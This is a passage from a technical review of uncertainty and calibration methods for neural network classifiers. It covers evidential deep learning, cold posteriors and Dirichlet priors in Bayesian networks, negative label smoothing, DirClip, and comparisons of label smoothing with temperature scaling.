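Shen and colleagues' theorem also repairs an earlier argument by Bengs and colleagues, who had offered separate proofs that too large a κ leaves uncertainty that never vanishes and that too small a κ makes the network certain too early. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs incorrectly set the differential entropy of a single point to zero instead of minus infinity. After correction, the claim about small κ fails, while the claim about large κ extends to every κ above zero.

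### What the experiments found

Bengs and colleagues' simulation of coin tosses is weaker evidence than they suggest. For a fair coin with κ = 10, the entropy of the predicted distribution fell from 8.19 bits after 1,000 tosses to 6.53 after 10,000 and 4.87 after 100,000. A Bayesian posterior narrows at the same rate. These figures fit a penalty applied once to the whole data set. The printed formula instead applies the penalty once per toss, which would make the entropy independent of the number of tosses. The simulation therefore shows that κ affects the spread, but not that the spread persists as data accumulate.

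To test that point, Shen and colleagues trained several of these methods on increasingly large samples of real images and measured mutual information on test images. Accuracy rose with the sample size, but mutual information stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate changed with κ, as the formula predicts.

A fair test also needs a standard for the right amount of spread. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They drew 100 training sets from the same source, trained an ordinary network on each, and measured how much the predictions for a given input varied. They then compared this variation with the spread of the Dirichlet distribution that a single network outputs.

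Jürgens and colleagues simulated a problem with two classes and one input variable, using up to 1,000 training examples. Without a penalty, the reported spread was close to zero. With a penalty of 0.01 on low entropy, it was wider but still far from the reference, especially where there were no training data. None of the six penalty strengths between 0 and 0.5 brought it close to the reference. They explain that the penalty fixes a total "uncertainty budget" for the training inputs, which the network can only divide among them.

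Some methods compute the loss from the mean prediction alone. The loss then does not determine α₀, since Dir(2, 1, 1) and Dir(200, 100, 100) have the same mean. Jürgens and colleagues trained a network this way 40 times on the same data without a penalty, and the predicted Dirichlet parameters varied widely between runs.

Jürgens and colleagues chose a reference distribution that describes how the results of one training procedure vary across samples, and they do not present it as the true epistemic uncertainty. A Bayesian with strong prior knowledge could reasonably report less uncertainty. But that does not justify a spread that stays the same however many examples the network sees.

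### Why the spread can still detect unfamiliar inputs

Shen and colleagues' theorem describes the optimal output for inputs like those in the training data. Without out-of-distribution training data, the loss does not determine α₀ for other inputs, and a network often gives unfamiliar inputs a smaller α₀. Detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires ranking them relative to familiar ones. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this explains why the methods do well at detection even though the size of the spread has no reliable meaning.

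Shen and colleagues compare the methods with energy-based detectors, which use the sum of the exponentiated logits, equal to α₀, as a sign of how familiar an input is. Across four values of κ between 0.0001 and 0.1, detection on CIFAR-10 improved steadily as κ decreased. But at κ = 0.0001 the matching ε is only 0.001, so the prior hardly smooths the mean. Choosing κ for detection may therefore sacrifice the calibration benefit.

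They measured detection with the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random unfamiliar image has a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, with mutual information as the uncertainty measure, belief matching averaged 94.3% over four kinds of unfamiliar image and evidential deep learning averaged 92.9%. Prior networks averaged only 76.0% despite their extra training data, and Shen and colleagues found that these networks did better without batch normalisation, a common type of layer. With CIFAR-100, the average fell to 70.6% for belief matching and 66.9% for evidential deep learning.

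### Replies and remedies

Liu and colleagues defend evidential deep learning as a form of generalised Bayesian updating, in which a label can count as more or less than one observation. With κ = 0.01, one label counts as 100 observations. They concede that the uncertainty it produces does not vanish with more data. They call this distributional uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the class probabilities for a given set of network weights. They reserve the term epistemic uncertainty for uncertainty about the weights themselves. This distinction makes the method consistent, but users still cannot tell from the spread of the Dirichlet whether more training data would help.

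In their experiments, the uncertainty mass K/α₀ rose and fell with mutual information and the variance of the class probabilities. All three decrease as α₀ grows if the mean stays fixed, so they were likely to agree closely whether or not α₀ had a sensible value. Uncertainty from an ensemble changed differently as images became more corrupted, which the critics would expect.

Liu and colleagues also proposed a version in which the prior weakens as an input's evidence grows. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.2%, against 90.1% for the best earlier variant. They also tested how well the uncertainty mass separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, using a measure related to the area under the ROC curve. The new version scored 92.6%, but with a standard deviation of 6.0 points across runs, and the earlier variant scored 85.0%. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100 instead, the new version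 scored lower than the earlier variant.

*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) applies the approach to clicks on ranked results. It accepts the criticism and treats the spread as a useful heuristic. It uses an entropy bonus and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point, so the amount of uncertainty depends on the strength of the bonus and on when training stops.

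Changing the loss is unlikely to solve the problem. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman concluded that there seems to be no strictly proper loss that scores a distribution over class probabilities against single labels. Shen and colleagues replied that this does not rule out Dirichlet outputs, because a network can learn from a target distribution instead of labels.

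They build the target by training many networks on different random subsets of the data and recording their predictions for each input. A single Dirichlet network then learns to reproduce the spread of those predictions. Its uncertainty fell towards zero as the training set grew, and its average detection score on CIFAR-10 was 94.9%, slightly above belief matching. An older method that learns from an ensemble in the same way scored 75.7% on CIFAR-100, five points more than belief matching. The final network takes as little compute to run as the others, but it requires training many networks first. Detection kept improving as the number of these networks rose from 5 to 100.

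## The view that the prior should raise confidence

Label smoothing, the confidence penalty and belief matching all pull predictions towards the even vector. Some researchers who work on Bayesian neural networks argue that the prior should instead favour confident predictions, which means a Dirichlet with α below 1, because benchmark data sets contain very few wrong labels. Part of the disagreement arises because a flat prior leads to complete confidence if training finds the single best prediction, but to very low confidence if a Bayesian averages over all possible predictions. Priors with α below 1 have raised accuracy in experiments, but they are hard to use with neural networks, and the problem they address has several other possible causes.

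### Bayesian neural networks and cold posteriors

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the network's weights, w. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over settings:

p(w | data) ∝ p(w) × Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

The first factor is the prior on the weights, usually a Gaussian centred on zero. The second is the likelihood, the product of the probabilities the network assigns to the training labels. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a large network, so researchers usually sample weight settings instead, for example by adding random noise to gradient descent. The prediction for a new input is the average of the sampled networks' class probabilities.

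A cold posterior is this distribution raised to the power 1/T, where the posterior temperature T is below 1. (This is unrelated to temperature scaling.) Lowering T concentrates the distribution on the settings with the highest posterior density, and as T approaches zero only the MAP estimate remains. If the prior and the likelihood are right, T should be 1 under Bayes' rule.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that a temperature of T = 1 worked poorly. They sampled the weights of a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10, and accuracy and log loss improved greatly once T fell below 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the averaged predictions beat those at T = 1 and those of an ordinarily trained single network. Calibration error and the Brier score improved too. For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative,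 the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2.

This "cold posterior effect" is awkward for Bayesians because a temperature of 0.01 treats each label as if it had appeared 100 times. Wenzel and colleagues found that many earlier papers had used low temperatures, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

### Why a flat prior gives 2% confidence

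In *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) trace the effect to aleatoric uncertainty. In regression, a modeller chooses how much measurement noise to assume. A softmax classifier has no such setting. A researcher who knows that every label is correct, and wants a network that fits every training example, would therefore use the same model as one who knows that many labels are wrong and wants the network to ignore some examples.

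Their main calculation, like Zhang and Sabuncu's derivation, gives each training input its own Dirichlet prior, in this case a flat one. With 100 classes and one observed label, the posterior mean for the labelled class is only 2/101, or about 2%. This is far too low for a training image whose label is certainly correct.

There are two ways to raise it. Applying a temperature T to the likelihood makes the label count 1/T times, so the labelled class gets the parameter 1 + 1/T. Alternatively, the modeller can keep T = 1 and lower the prior's α, which Kapoor and colleagues call the noisy Dirichlet model. (Dimitrios Milios and colleagues had proposed it in 2018 for another kind of classifier.) A value of 0.01 for either T or α gives the labelled class a mean of 50.5%:

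| Model with 100 classes | Posterior after one label | Mean for the labelled class | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, T = 1 | Dir(2, 1, …, 1) | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| α = 1, T = 0.01 | Dir(101, 1, …, 1) | 0.505 | 0.035 |
| α = 0.01, T = 1 | Dir(1.01, 0.01, …, 0.01) | 0.505 | 0.289 |

The last two models have the same mean but describe different beliefs. Under the cold likelihood, nearly every plausible vector gives the labelled class about half the probability and spreads the rest thinly over the other 99. Under the noisy Dirichlet model, most plausible vectors concentrate on a few classes, and the labelled class can have almost any probability between 0 and 1.

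With 100 classes, label smoothing with ε = 0.5 and belief matching with κ = 0.01 have exactly the same target, 50.5%. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as raising confidence because they start from a posterior mean of 2%, while a practitioner who uses label smoothing starts from a one-hot target of 100% and describes it as lowering confidence. The two sides therefore do not always disagree about how confident a prediction should be.

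The 2% figure assumes a flat and independent prior for each input, whereas a prior on weights links the predictions for similar inputs, so the figure does not predict what a real network will do. Kapoor and colleagues say that the actual posterior may be more or less confident than their calculation suggests. They also say that CIFAR-10 has essentially no aleatoric uncertainty, which is only roughly true, since people disagree about some of its images.

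Wenzel and colleagues objected that a cold likelihood is not a proper probability distribution over labels. For the cat photograph with class probabilities (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), a temperature of 0.5 squares each number, and the squares sum to only 0.51. Kapoor and colleagues reply that the missing 0.49 could belong to an extra class that never appears in the data, or that the model can count each label as 1/T observations. Both readings make the mathematics consistent. The second still requires a reason to count a label more than once, and their reason is that the labels are known to be clean.

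### How data augmentation softens the likelihood

Kapoor and colleagues showed that data augmentation, such as random flips and crops, weakens the labels in a Bayesian network. Suppose each photograph has M possible versions. The sampling program picks one at random at each step, so on average it follows the slope of

(1/M) Σⱼ ln p(y | version j, w)

The likelihood of each version is therefore raised to the power 1/M, so each version counts as 1/M of a label. The effect depends on how closely the network's predictions for the versions agree. If all the versions are exact copies, the fractions add up to one full label and nothing changes. If the predictions were independent, each version would have only its own 1/M of a label. With ten classes, a flat prior and 100 independent versions, the mean probability of the labelled class would fall from 18.2% to 10.1%, close to the 10% expected from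 blind guessing.

A posterior temperature of 1/M makes each version count as a full label again. This overcounts the evidence when the versions are similar, so the best temperature should lie between 1/M and 1.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 broadly fit this account. Networks trained with a single kind of flip (M = 2) had the best test log loss at T = 1. With random crops, which allow about 100 versions of each image, the best temperatures were between 0.01 and 0.1. With AugMix, which chains many kinds of alteration, they were 0.0001 or lower. Augmentation also worsened the fit to the original training images across a wide range of temperatures.

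Kapoor and colleagues treat the softening as a distortion to correct. Full confidence is appropriate for a mirrored photograph of a cat, which is still plainly a cat, but some alterations make an image harder to identify, and a photograph that is mostly noise should have a softer label. Heinonen, Kampffmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing*, add noise or blur to training images and smooth the labels more as the damage increases. The resulting networks had error rates below 10% on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10.

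### Tempering and smoothing compared

Heinonen and colleagues compare tempering and label smoothing, the two ways of weakening a label, by adding the weakened label to a flat Dirichlet with three classes. A full label gives Dir(2, 1, 1). Tempering keeps two thirds of the label and gives Dir(5/3, 1, 1). Label smoothing with ε = 0.5 gives Dir(5/3, 7/6, 7/6). They chose different strengths for the two methods so that the labelled class has the same parameter in both cases.

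| Label | Dirichlet | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Dir(2, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.500, 0.250, 0.250) |
| Tempered | Dir(5/3, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.455, 0.273, 0.273) |
| Smoothed | Dir(5/3, 7/6, 7/6) | (0.667, 0.167, 0.167) | (0.417, 0.292, 0.292) |
| Cold, T = 0.5 | Dir(3, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) |

Tempering changes how steeply the density rises towards the corner but leaves the peak there, whereas smoothing moves the peak into the interior. A network trained to find the peak for each example would approach complete confidence under any tempering, because the temperature only changes the weight of the data relative to penalties such as weight decay. A Bayesian network averages over the density, so its confidence does respond to the temperature. The cold posterior effect therefore concerns networks that average over weights and does not suggest that an ordinary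 classifier needs more confidence.

### Negative pseudo-counts

The noisy Dirichlet model looks very different when α is used as a direct penalty on a single prediction. The MAP estimate adds α − 1 pseudo-counts to each class, which is negative when α is below 1. The loss then rewards the network for making wrong classes less likely, beyond what the label already requires. For ten classes the weights are as follows, where b is again the total number of pseudo-counts:

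| α | b | Weight on correct class | Weight on each wrong class | Matching ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.011 | 0.111 | 1.011 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.5 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −1 |
| 0.9 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −∞ (limit) |
| 0.8 | −2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | none |
| 0.01 | −9.9 | 0.01 | −0.99 | none |

Values of α between 1 − 1/K and 1 correspond to label smoothing with a negative ε. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied this method in *To Smooth or Not?* and called it negative label smoothing. With three classes and ε = −0.3, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1). The entries still sum to one, but they are no longer probabilities. The corresponding Dirichlet prior has α = 0.923.

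The loss has no minimum when every label is clean. At α = 0.95 with ten classes, it falls by about 0.45 for each unit added to the logit gap between the correct class and the others, and the gap can grow without limit. Wei and colleagues observed this on a small two-class data set, where the average loss on clean labels reached −36.8 at ε = −0.25 and −333 at ε = −0.67.

They recommend the method for data with many wrong labels, which seems to contradict Kapoor and colleagues. Suppose two classes have random errors in 10% of their labels. The average label for inputs whose true class is the first is then (0.9, 0.1). Negative smoothing with ε = −0.25 multiplies it by 1.25 and subtracts 0.125 from each entry, which gives (1, 0). The negative weights exactly cancel the softening that the errors caused. In general, Wei and colleagues proved that if ε* is the best strength for clean labels and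 a share e of labels flip in each direction, the best strength for the noisy labels is

ε = (ε* − 2e) / (1 − 2e)

The best strength is therefore negative once the error rate exceeds half of ε*. Their results on CIFAR-10, with some training labels replaced at random by another class, show the test accuracy in percent and the strength that produced it:

| Labels replaced | No smoothing | Best positive ε | Best negative ε |
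|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.44 | 93.05 (0.4) | 93.55 (−0.4) |
| 20% | 85.08 | 88.88 (0.8) | 88.94 (−6) |
| 40% | 80.42 | 82.11 (0.6) | 84.52 (−6) |
| 60% | 75.34 | 74.21 (0.4) | 77.42 (−6) |

The advantage of negative smoothing grows with the error rate. The comparison slightly favors negative smoothing, because the experiment tried six negative strengths and only three positive ones. Positive smoothing did better, 90.49% to 89.70%, when 20% of labels were changed in a way that depended on their class. Several methods designed for noisy labels did much better than either.

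Wei and colleagues' theorem concerns the average label over many similar inputs, where random errors make the network less confident than it should be about the true class. Kapoor and colleagues instead consider how closely a network should fit each individual label. A network that fits wrong labels closely will learn the errors, and negative smoothing could make this worse because it strengthens whatever the network already predicts. Consistent with this, Wei and colleagues got much better results when they trained first with ordinary cross-entropy, while the network learned mostly correct labels, and then switched to negative smoothing.

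### Why the prior fails over weights

Kapoor and colleagues could not use the noisy Dirichlet prior directly because training became unstable. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, explained why. When α is below 1, the density becomes infinite at the edges of the space of class probabilities. Its integral over that space is still finite because the regions near the edges are small enough. But a network's weights range over all real numbers. Increasing the bias term of one output logit without limit drives the other class probabilities towards zero, and the density keeps rising. The integral over that bias term is therefore infinite, and adding a label does not make it finite.

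Their proof leaves out the usual Gaussian prior on the weights. For a single constant term, that prior would keep the combined density bounded, because a Gaussian density falls faster than the Dirichlet density rises. It cannot do this for deep networks in general. If a logit is proportional to the product of weights in three or more layers, increasing those weights together makes the Dirichlet factor grow faster than the Gaussian factor shrinks.

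Kapoor and colleagues worked around the instability with an approximation that gives each logit its own Gaussian distribution. If α̃ₖ is the posterior Dirichlet parameter for class k, the variance and mean of the Gaussian are

σₖ² = ln(1 + 1/α̃ₖ)

μₖ = ln α̃ₖ − σₖ²/2

The noisy Dirichlet model requires α̃ₖ to be α + 1 for the labelled class and α for the others. Their printed formula mistakenly has 1 + α for the labelled class and 1 for the others. With 100 classes and α = 0.01, the correct parameters give mean logits of −0.33 for the labelled class and −6.91 for the others, and a softmax of these means gives the labelled class a probability of 0.88. The printed parameters give mean logits of −0.33 and −0.35, so the labelled class gets a probability of only 0.01, about the same as a uniform guess. Marek and colleagues print the right parameters but omit the square on σₖ, so the correct formula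 uses their parameters and the σₖ² from the other version.

On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, the ordinary likelihood needed a temperature of T = 0.001 for its best accuracy. The noisy Dirichlet model with α = 0.000001 came close to the best result at T = 1, and its accuracy hardly changed as T fell. When Kapoor and colleagues added wrong labels, the best α and temperature depended on how many they added. On a reduced version of ImageNet with many wrong labels, the noisy Dirichlet model clearly beat tempering.

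Marek and colleagues showed that changing the prior alone does not produce these results. The labelled class has a different mean and variance from the others, so the label adds a term with the square of ln p_y to the log density, whereas an ordinary likelihood adds only ln p_y. They separated the approximation into its implied prior and its implied likelihood and tested each on CIFAR-10. The two together matched a cold posterior, but neither did so alone, so the experiments do not support the claim that a confident prior with a standard likelihood is enough.

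### A clipped Dirichlet prior

To test that claim properly, Marek and colleagues introduced DirClip, which sets a floor v under each log-probability:

ln p(p₁, …, p_K) = Σₖ (α − 1) max(ln pₖ, v) + constant

With v = −10, the prior density stops increasing once a class's probability falls below about 0.00005. This gives the density an upper limit, so a Gaussian prior on the weights is enough to make the distribution valid, as it is for label smoothing. The likelihood remains standard and the temperature 1.

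They used DirClip with the 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation. With a flat prior (α = 1), the sampled networks classified 88% of training images correctly, and their averaged predictions were right on 89% of test images. Lowering α raised training accuracy to 99% and test accuracy to almost 94%, close to what a cold posterior achieves. This is the best evidence that a confident prior can substitute for a low temperature.

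Training from random weights succeeded only when α was above 0.8. Below that value, accuracy fell to 10%, the rate of blind guessing. The cause is a contest between the label and the prior. Suppose the network is almost certain of a wrong class. The label raises the correct logit and lowers the wrong one, each with a slope of 1, so it closes the gap at a rate of 2. The prior favours whichever class is already ahead, and it widens the gap at a rate of K(1 − α). The label wins only if

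α > (K − 2)/K

For ten classes the threshold is 0.8, as in the experiment. It rises to 0.98 for 100 classes and 0.998 for 1,000, so the range of safe values almost disappears. Negative label smoothing always keeps α above the threshold, since it requires α above 1 − 1/K. The value of 0.01 in the 100-class calculation is far below the threshold.

Marek and colleagues avoided the failure by starting from a network that already classified every training image correctly, so that the prior strengthened correct predictions. This allowed much smaller values of α, but it required very low learning rates and between 10,000 and 50,000 passes through the data for each sampled network. The good results at low α depend on this starting point as well as on the prior. On a plane through the weights of three trained networks, the point with the highest DirClip density had a training accuracy of only 10%,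 and a sampler that explored the weights more widely might find such points.

As DirClip's α fell, test accuracy rose but the likelihood of the test labels got worse, whereas a cold posterior improved both. Individual DirClip networks misclassified almost 10% of test images while giving the true class a log-probability below −10. No network from the cold posterior did this. Averaging many networks reduces the damage, because one network that gives the true class a reasonable probability can keep the average from being extremely low. DirClip needed about 200 networks to reach a likelihood that the cold posterior reached with about 20, and most of the experiments used eight.

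### Rewarding confidence directly

These extreme errors occur because a Dirichlet with α below 1 has a high density when any class probability is tiny, even if the largest one is modest. Marek and colleagues compared two predictions for three classes under DirClip with α = 0.01. The prediction (99%, 0.5%, 0.5%) had a density of 3.6. A prediction that split its probability almost evenly between two classes and left 0.00002% for the third had a density of 1,102, about 300 times as high. For the animal classifier, such a prior would give a higher density to a prediction split between cat and dog, with almost no probability on fox, than to a prediction of 99% cat.

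The size of this preference depends on the floor. The published densities fit a floor of v = −15. The ratio would be 465 without a floor and 2.2 with a floor of v = −10.

Marek and colleagues therefore proposed a "confidence prior", which looks only at the largest class probability:

p(p₁, …, p_K) ∝ (maxₖ pₖ)^(1/T − 1)

At T = 0.01 the exponent is 99, so a 99% prediction has a density about 10²⁹ times that of an even split between two classes. If the top class is the labelled one, multiplying this prior by the ordinary likelihood gives p_y^(1/T), which is exactly the cold likelihood. Marek and colleagues proved that this product and the cold likelihood also agree in the limit as T approaches zero, even when the top class is wrong. A cold posterior can thus approximate ordinary Bayesian inference with a confident prior, although the approximation is worst at temperatures near 0.1.

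The confidence prior cannot replace cold posteriors in practice, because it favors confidence in any class, including the wrong one. At T = 0.01, a two-class prediction that gives the labelled class 1% and the wrong class 99% is a local peak. The density there is about 270 times lower than at complete confidence in the correct class, so the peak hardly affects an exact calculation, but a program that moves in small steps can get stuck there. At a much lower temperature, Marek and colleagues estimated that more than 99.9999% of the probability lay on the correct side, yet up to half of the runs could end on the wrong side. The cold likelihood has no such local peak, and they still recommend it as the practical choice.

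### Other causes of cold posteriors

If clean labels fully explained the cold posterior effect, the best temperature would measure how clean a data set is. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) makes a version of this argument. Suppose a data set includes an image only if S people independently give it the same label. The probability that all S choose class y is p_y^S, which is a likelihood with a temperature of 1/S. The match is not exact, because the standard method ignores the discarded images and does not apply the same agreement rule to its test predictions. Kapoor and colleagues' network also worked best at a temperature of 0.001, which would require about 1,000 people to agree on every image, so curation can explain only a small part of why that temperature is so low.

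Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, tested the main explanations for the cold posterior effect separately. They found no effect on a real curated data set, but they could produce it with artificial curation, data augmentation or a bad prior on the weights. The prior matters most when data are scarce, and when they trained on random subsets of different sizes, the effect was stronger on smaller subsets. Curation cannot account for this, because it affects a small random subset as much as the full set.

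Kapoor and colleagues answer that augmentation still causes the cold posterior effect in most practical cases. They cite a very compute-intensive study by Pavel Izmailov and others, which found no such effect in any of Wenzel and colleagues' cases once augmentation was off. Noci and colleagues disagree about the film-review network, where they count the original result as an effect without augmentation. Kapoor and colleagues also varied the scale of the Gaussian weight prior and found that no value at T = 1 matched the accuracy of a cold posterior. Marek and colleagues found that this scale strongly affects a network's confidence before training but has almost no effect on it afterwards. Changing the scale of a standard weight prior is therefore not a substitute for a prior on the predictions.

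Underfitting may connect several of these causes. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a doctoral thesis, argues that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the posterior at T = 1 underfits the data. It also shows that a cold posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different prior and likelihood, so tuning T amounts to choosing a better model. Marek and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since training accuracy almost perfectly predicted test accuracy across their methods.

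More recent work shows that a low temperature can help even when the model is exactly right. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, studied a common approximation that treats every weight as independent. In a linear model with two inputs that are always equal, only the sum of the weights matters. With ten observations at inputs of 1, and both the noise variance and the prior variance equal to 1, the exact variance of the sum is 2/21, or 0.095. The approximation gives 2/11, or 0.182, because it cannot represent one weight falling as the other rises. A temperature of about 0.52 corrects this. The approximation also greatly underestimates the variance when the two inputs differ, which never happens in the training data, and a temperature above 1 would help there. Odgers and colleagues proved that overestimated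 variance on data like the training data is a general feature of this approximation in such linear models.

This matters for neural networks as well. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven approximate methods on three image data sets, each with four weight priors and temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001, without augmentation. The four priors gave almost the same results, but the methods differed widely. Those that treat weights as independent improved markedly at low temperatures, while those that train several networks and push them apart changed little. The experiments used fixed settings for each prior and no priors on the predictions, so they do not test the noisy Dirichlet model or DirClip.

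Low temperatures also help in reinforcement learning, where there are no human labels to curate. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that Bayesian networks learning to play small video games scored higher as the temperature fell. A low best temperature is therefore weak evidence that labels are clean. To justify α below 1 on the grounds that labels are clean, a practitioner needs to check the labels directly, for example by having several people label a sample of the inputs.

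## Whether to penalise confidence in training or correct it afterwards

A practitioner who only wants calibrated probabilities may not need a prior on the predictions. They can instead train on one-hot labels, let the network become overconfident, and then fit a temperature on held-out labels. Supporters of training penalties argue that label smoothing needs no separate correction step and often makes the classifier more accurate. Opponents argue that a penalty distorts the probabilities in ways that a later correction can't fully repair. On image data, most recent evidence favours temperature scaling for calibration. The penalties do better on some other data sets, mainly because they produce a better classifier.

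### The bias of a penalised optimum

The label smoothing objective itself causes miscalibration. Even with unlimited data, the model's predicted probability for a class with true probability η approaches (1 − ε)η + ε/K, which is lower than η by ε(η − 1/K). This gap is largest for the most certain predictions.

The confidence penalty has a bias too. Setting the slopes of its loss to zero gives the relation between the true probabilities and the network's output p:

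ηₖ = pₖ (1 + c (ln pₖ + H(p)))

The table compares the two biases for ten classes, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other nine. The strengths, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.24, are chosen to give the same output for a class that is certain.

| True top probability | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| 0.99 | 0.901 | 0.885 |
| 0.9 | 0.820 | 0.749 |
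| 0.7 | 0.640 | 0.555 |
| 0.5 | 0.460 | 0.396 |

Both methods make the network underconfident, and the confidence penalty has a much stronger effect when the input is ambiguous. Under label smoothing, a network that always picks the most likely class ends up with an ECE of ε(accuracy − 1/K). With ten classes, an accuracy of 95% and ε = 0.1, the ECE is 0.085.

At this ideal optimum, the bias can be removed exactly. For label smoothing, subtracting ε/K from each output and dividing by 1 − ε turns 0.901 back into 0.99. The formula above does the same for the confidence penalty. Temperature scaling cannot remove the bias exactly, because different predictions need different temperatures. Under label smoothing, restoring 0.99 requires a temperature of 0.65, while restoring 0.5 requires 0.93. Using 0.65 for both would make the second prediction 0.72 instead of 0.5, so the network would be overconfident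 on ambiguous inputs.

### How the bias can cancel overfitting

A network that memorises its finite training set is usually too confident on new inputs. Label smoothing biases the network towards underconfidence, so the two errors can cancel.

An extreme case shows what the best strength depends on. Suppose a network is as confident on every test image as on the training images it has memorised. Its confidence is then always 1 − ε + ε/K, which matches its accuracy on average when

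ε = (1 − accuracy) × K/(K − 1)

With ten classes, the best ε is 0.011 at an accuracy of 99%, 0.1 at 91% and 0.278 at 75%. Real networks are less confident on harder test images, so they usually need less smoothing than this formula suggests, and some need none. Hekler and colleagues found that recent image classifiers were underconfident on ImageNet, and more smoothing would make that worse. An ε that works for one network and data set is therefore only a starting point for another.

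### The case for label smoothing

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) compared label smoothing directly with temperature scaling. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and a Transformer to translate English into German. For the Transformer, they measured the calibration of next-token predictions given the correct preceding tokens. The table shows the ECE of each model.

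| Task | One-hot labels | One-hot labels, then temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (ε = 0.05) |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (ε = 0.1) |
| Translation | 0.056 | 0.018 (T = 1.13) | 0.019 (ε = 0.1) |

Label smoothing removed most of the miscalibration on CIFAR-100 and in translation, and about half on ImageNet, where Müller and colleagues did not tune ε extensively. Temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than label smoothing on all three tasks, although two of the differences were tiny. The experiment supports using label smoothing in place of temperature scaling, but does not show that it calibrates better.

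Most of label smoothing's improvement on CIFAR-100 must come from its effect on training itself, because cancellation alone is too small to explain it. The network trained on one-hot labels was overconfident by about 0.15 on average, and label smoothing removed at least 0.12 of that. Mixing the original network's predictions with the even vector at ε = 0.05 would have lowered its confidence by less than 0.05. Smoothing gives the logits a finite target, so training no longer keeps pushing them higher as it does with one-hot labels.

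The translation experiment also shows how limited a measure ECE is. The smoothed translator had a better BLEU score than the one-hot translator but a worse log loss, whatever temperature Müller and colleagues used. Raising the temperature of the one-hot translator improved its BLEU score slightly, but not enough to match the smoothed translator's. Changing the temperature of the smoothed translator worsened both its calibration and its translations. The two translators had almost the same ECE after correction, so calibration can explain only part of the gain in translation quality.

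### An explanation from neural collapse

Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, looked for the cause in the network's last hidden layer. In neural collapse, which happens late in training, the activations for all examples of a class gather around one point, and the points for different classes become equally far apart. With three classes, they form an equilateral triangle.

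They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another set of small pictures, for 800 passes through the data without augmentation. Label smoothing with ε = 0.05 gave lower test error than one-hot labels. It also made the collapse faster and more complete, and spaced the classes more evenly when clusters were equally tight. The even spacing follows from the loss. For a fixed probability on the correct class, the smoothed loss is lowest when the other classes share the rest equally, while the one-hot loss does not depend on how they share it.

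Guo, Ross and colleagues argue that very tight clusters make a network overconfident, even when it is wrong. Cluster tightness cannot be the whole explanation, because label smoothing, which they associate with better calibration, produced the tighter clusters. They explain this by the fact that label smoothing also limits the size of the activations and of the last layer's weights. The logits are products of the two, so smaller activations and weights make predictions less extreme.

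If this explanation is right, it also supports using temperature scaling, which changes the size of the logits directly. Label smoothing would then need some further benefit, such as better features, to justify using it in training. Long training without augmentation encourages overfitting, so these experiments are better evidence about the mechanism than about how much smoothing helps in ordinary use.

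### What remains after temperature scaling

In 2021 Deng-Bao Wang, Lei Feng and Min-Ling Zhang argued that regularised networks may be better calibrated at first but gain less from a later correction. A fair comparison therefore has to apply the same correction to every network.

Horowitz and Gal (*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, 2026) did this for eight training methods on eleven combinations of dataset and network. They chose each method's settings by log loss on held-out labels and then fitted the temperature on the same labels. The table shows their results for one-hot and smoothed labels, before and after temperature scaling. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of small images. Helena, Jannis and Covertype are tables of measurements, and 20 Newsgroups is a collection of online posts.

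| Data (network) | Log loss, one-hot | Log loss, smoothed | ECE in %, one-hot | ECE in %, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-50) | 0.2065 → 0.1863 | 0.2285 → 0.2191 | 2.46 → 0.64 | 3.98 → 1.41 |
| CIFAR-10 (WideResNet) | 0.1972 → 0.1575 | 0.1838 → 0.1832 | 2.75 → 0.70 | 1.64 → 1.19 |
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-50) | 0.8782 → 0.8489 | 0.8966 → 0.8951 | 5.90 → 1.61 | 1.39 → 2.52 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.4704 → 1.4415 | 1.4816 → 1.4563 | 5.75 → 1.98 | 4.63 → 2.46 |
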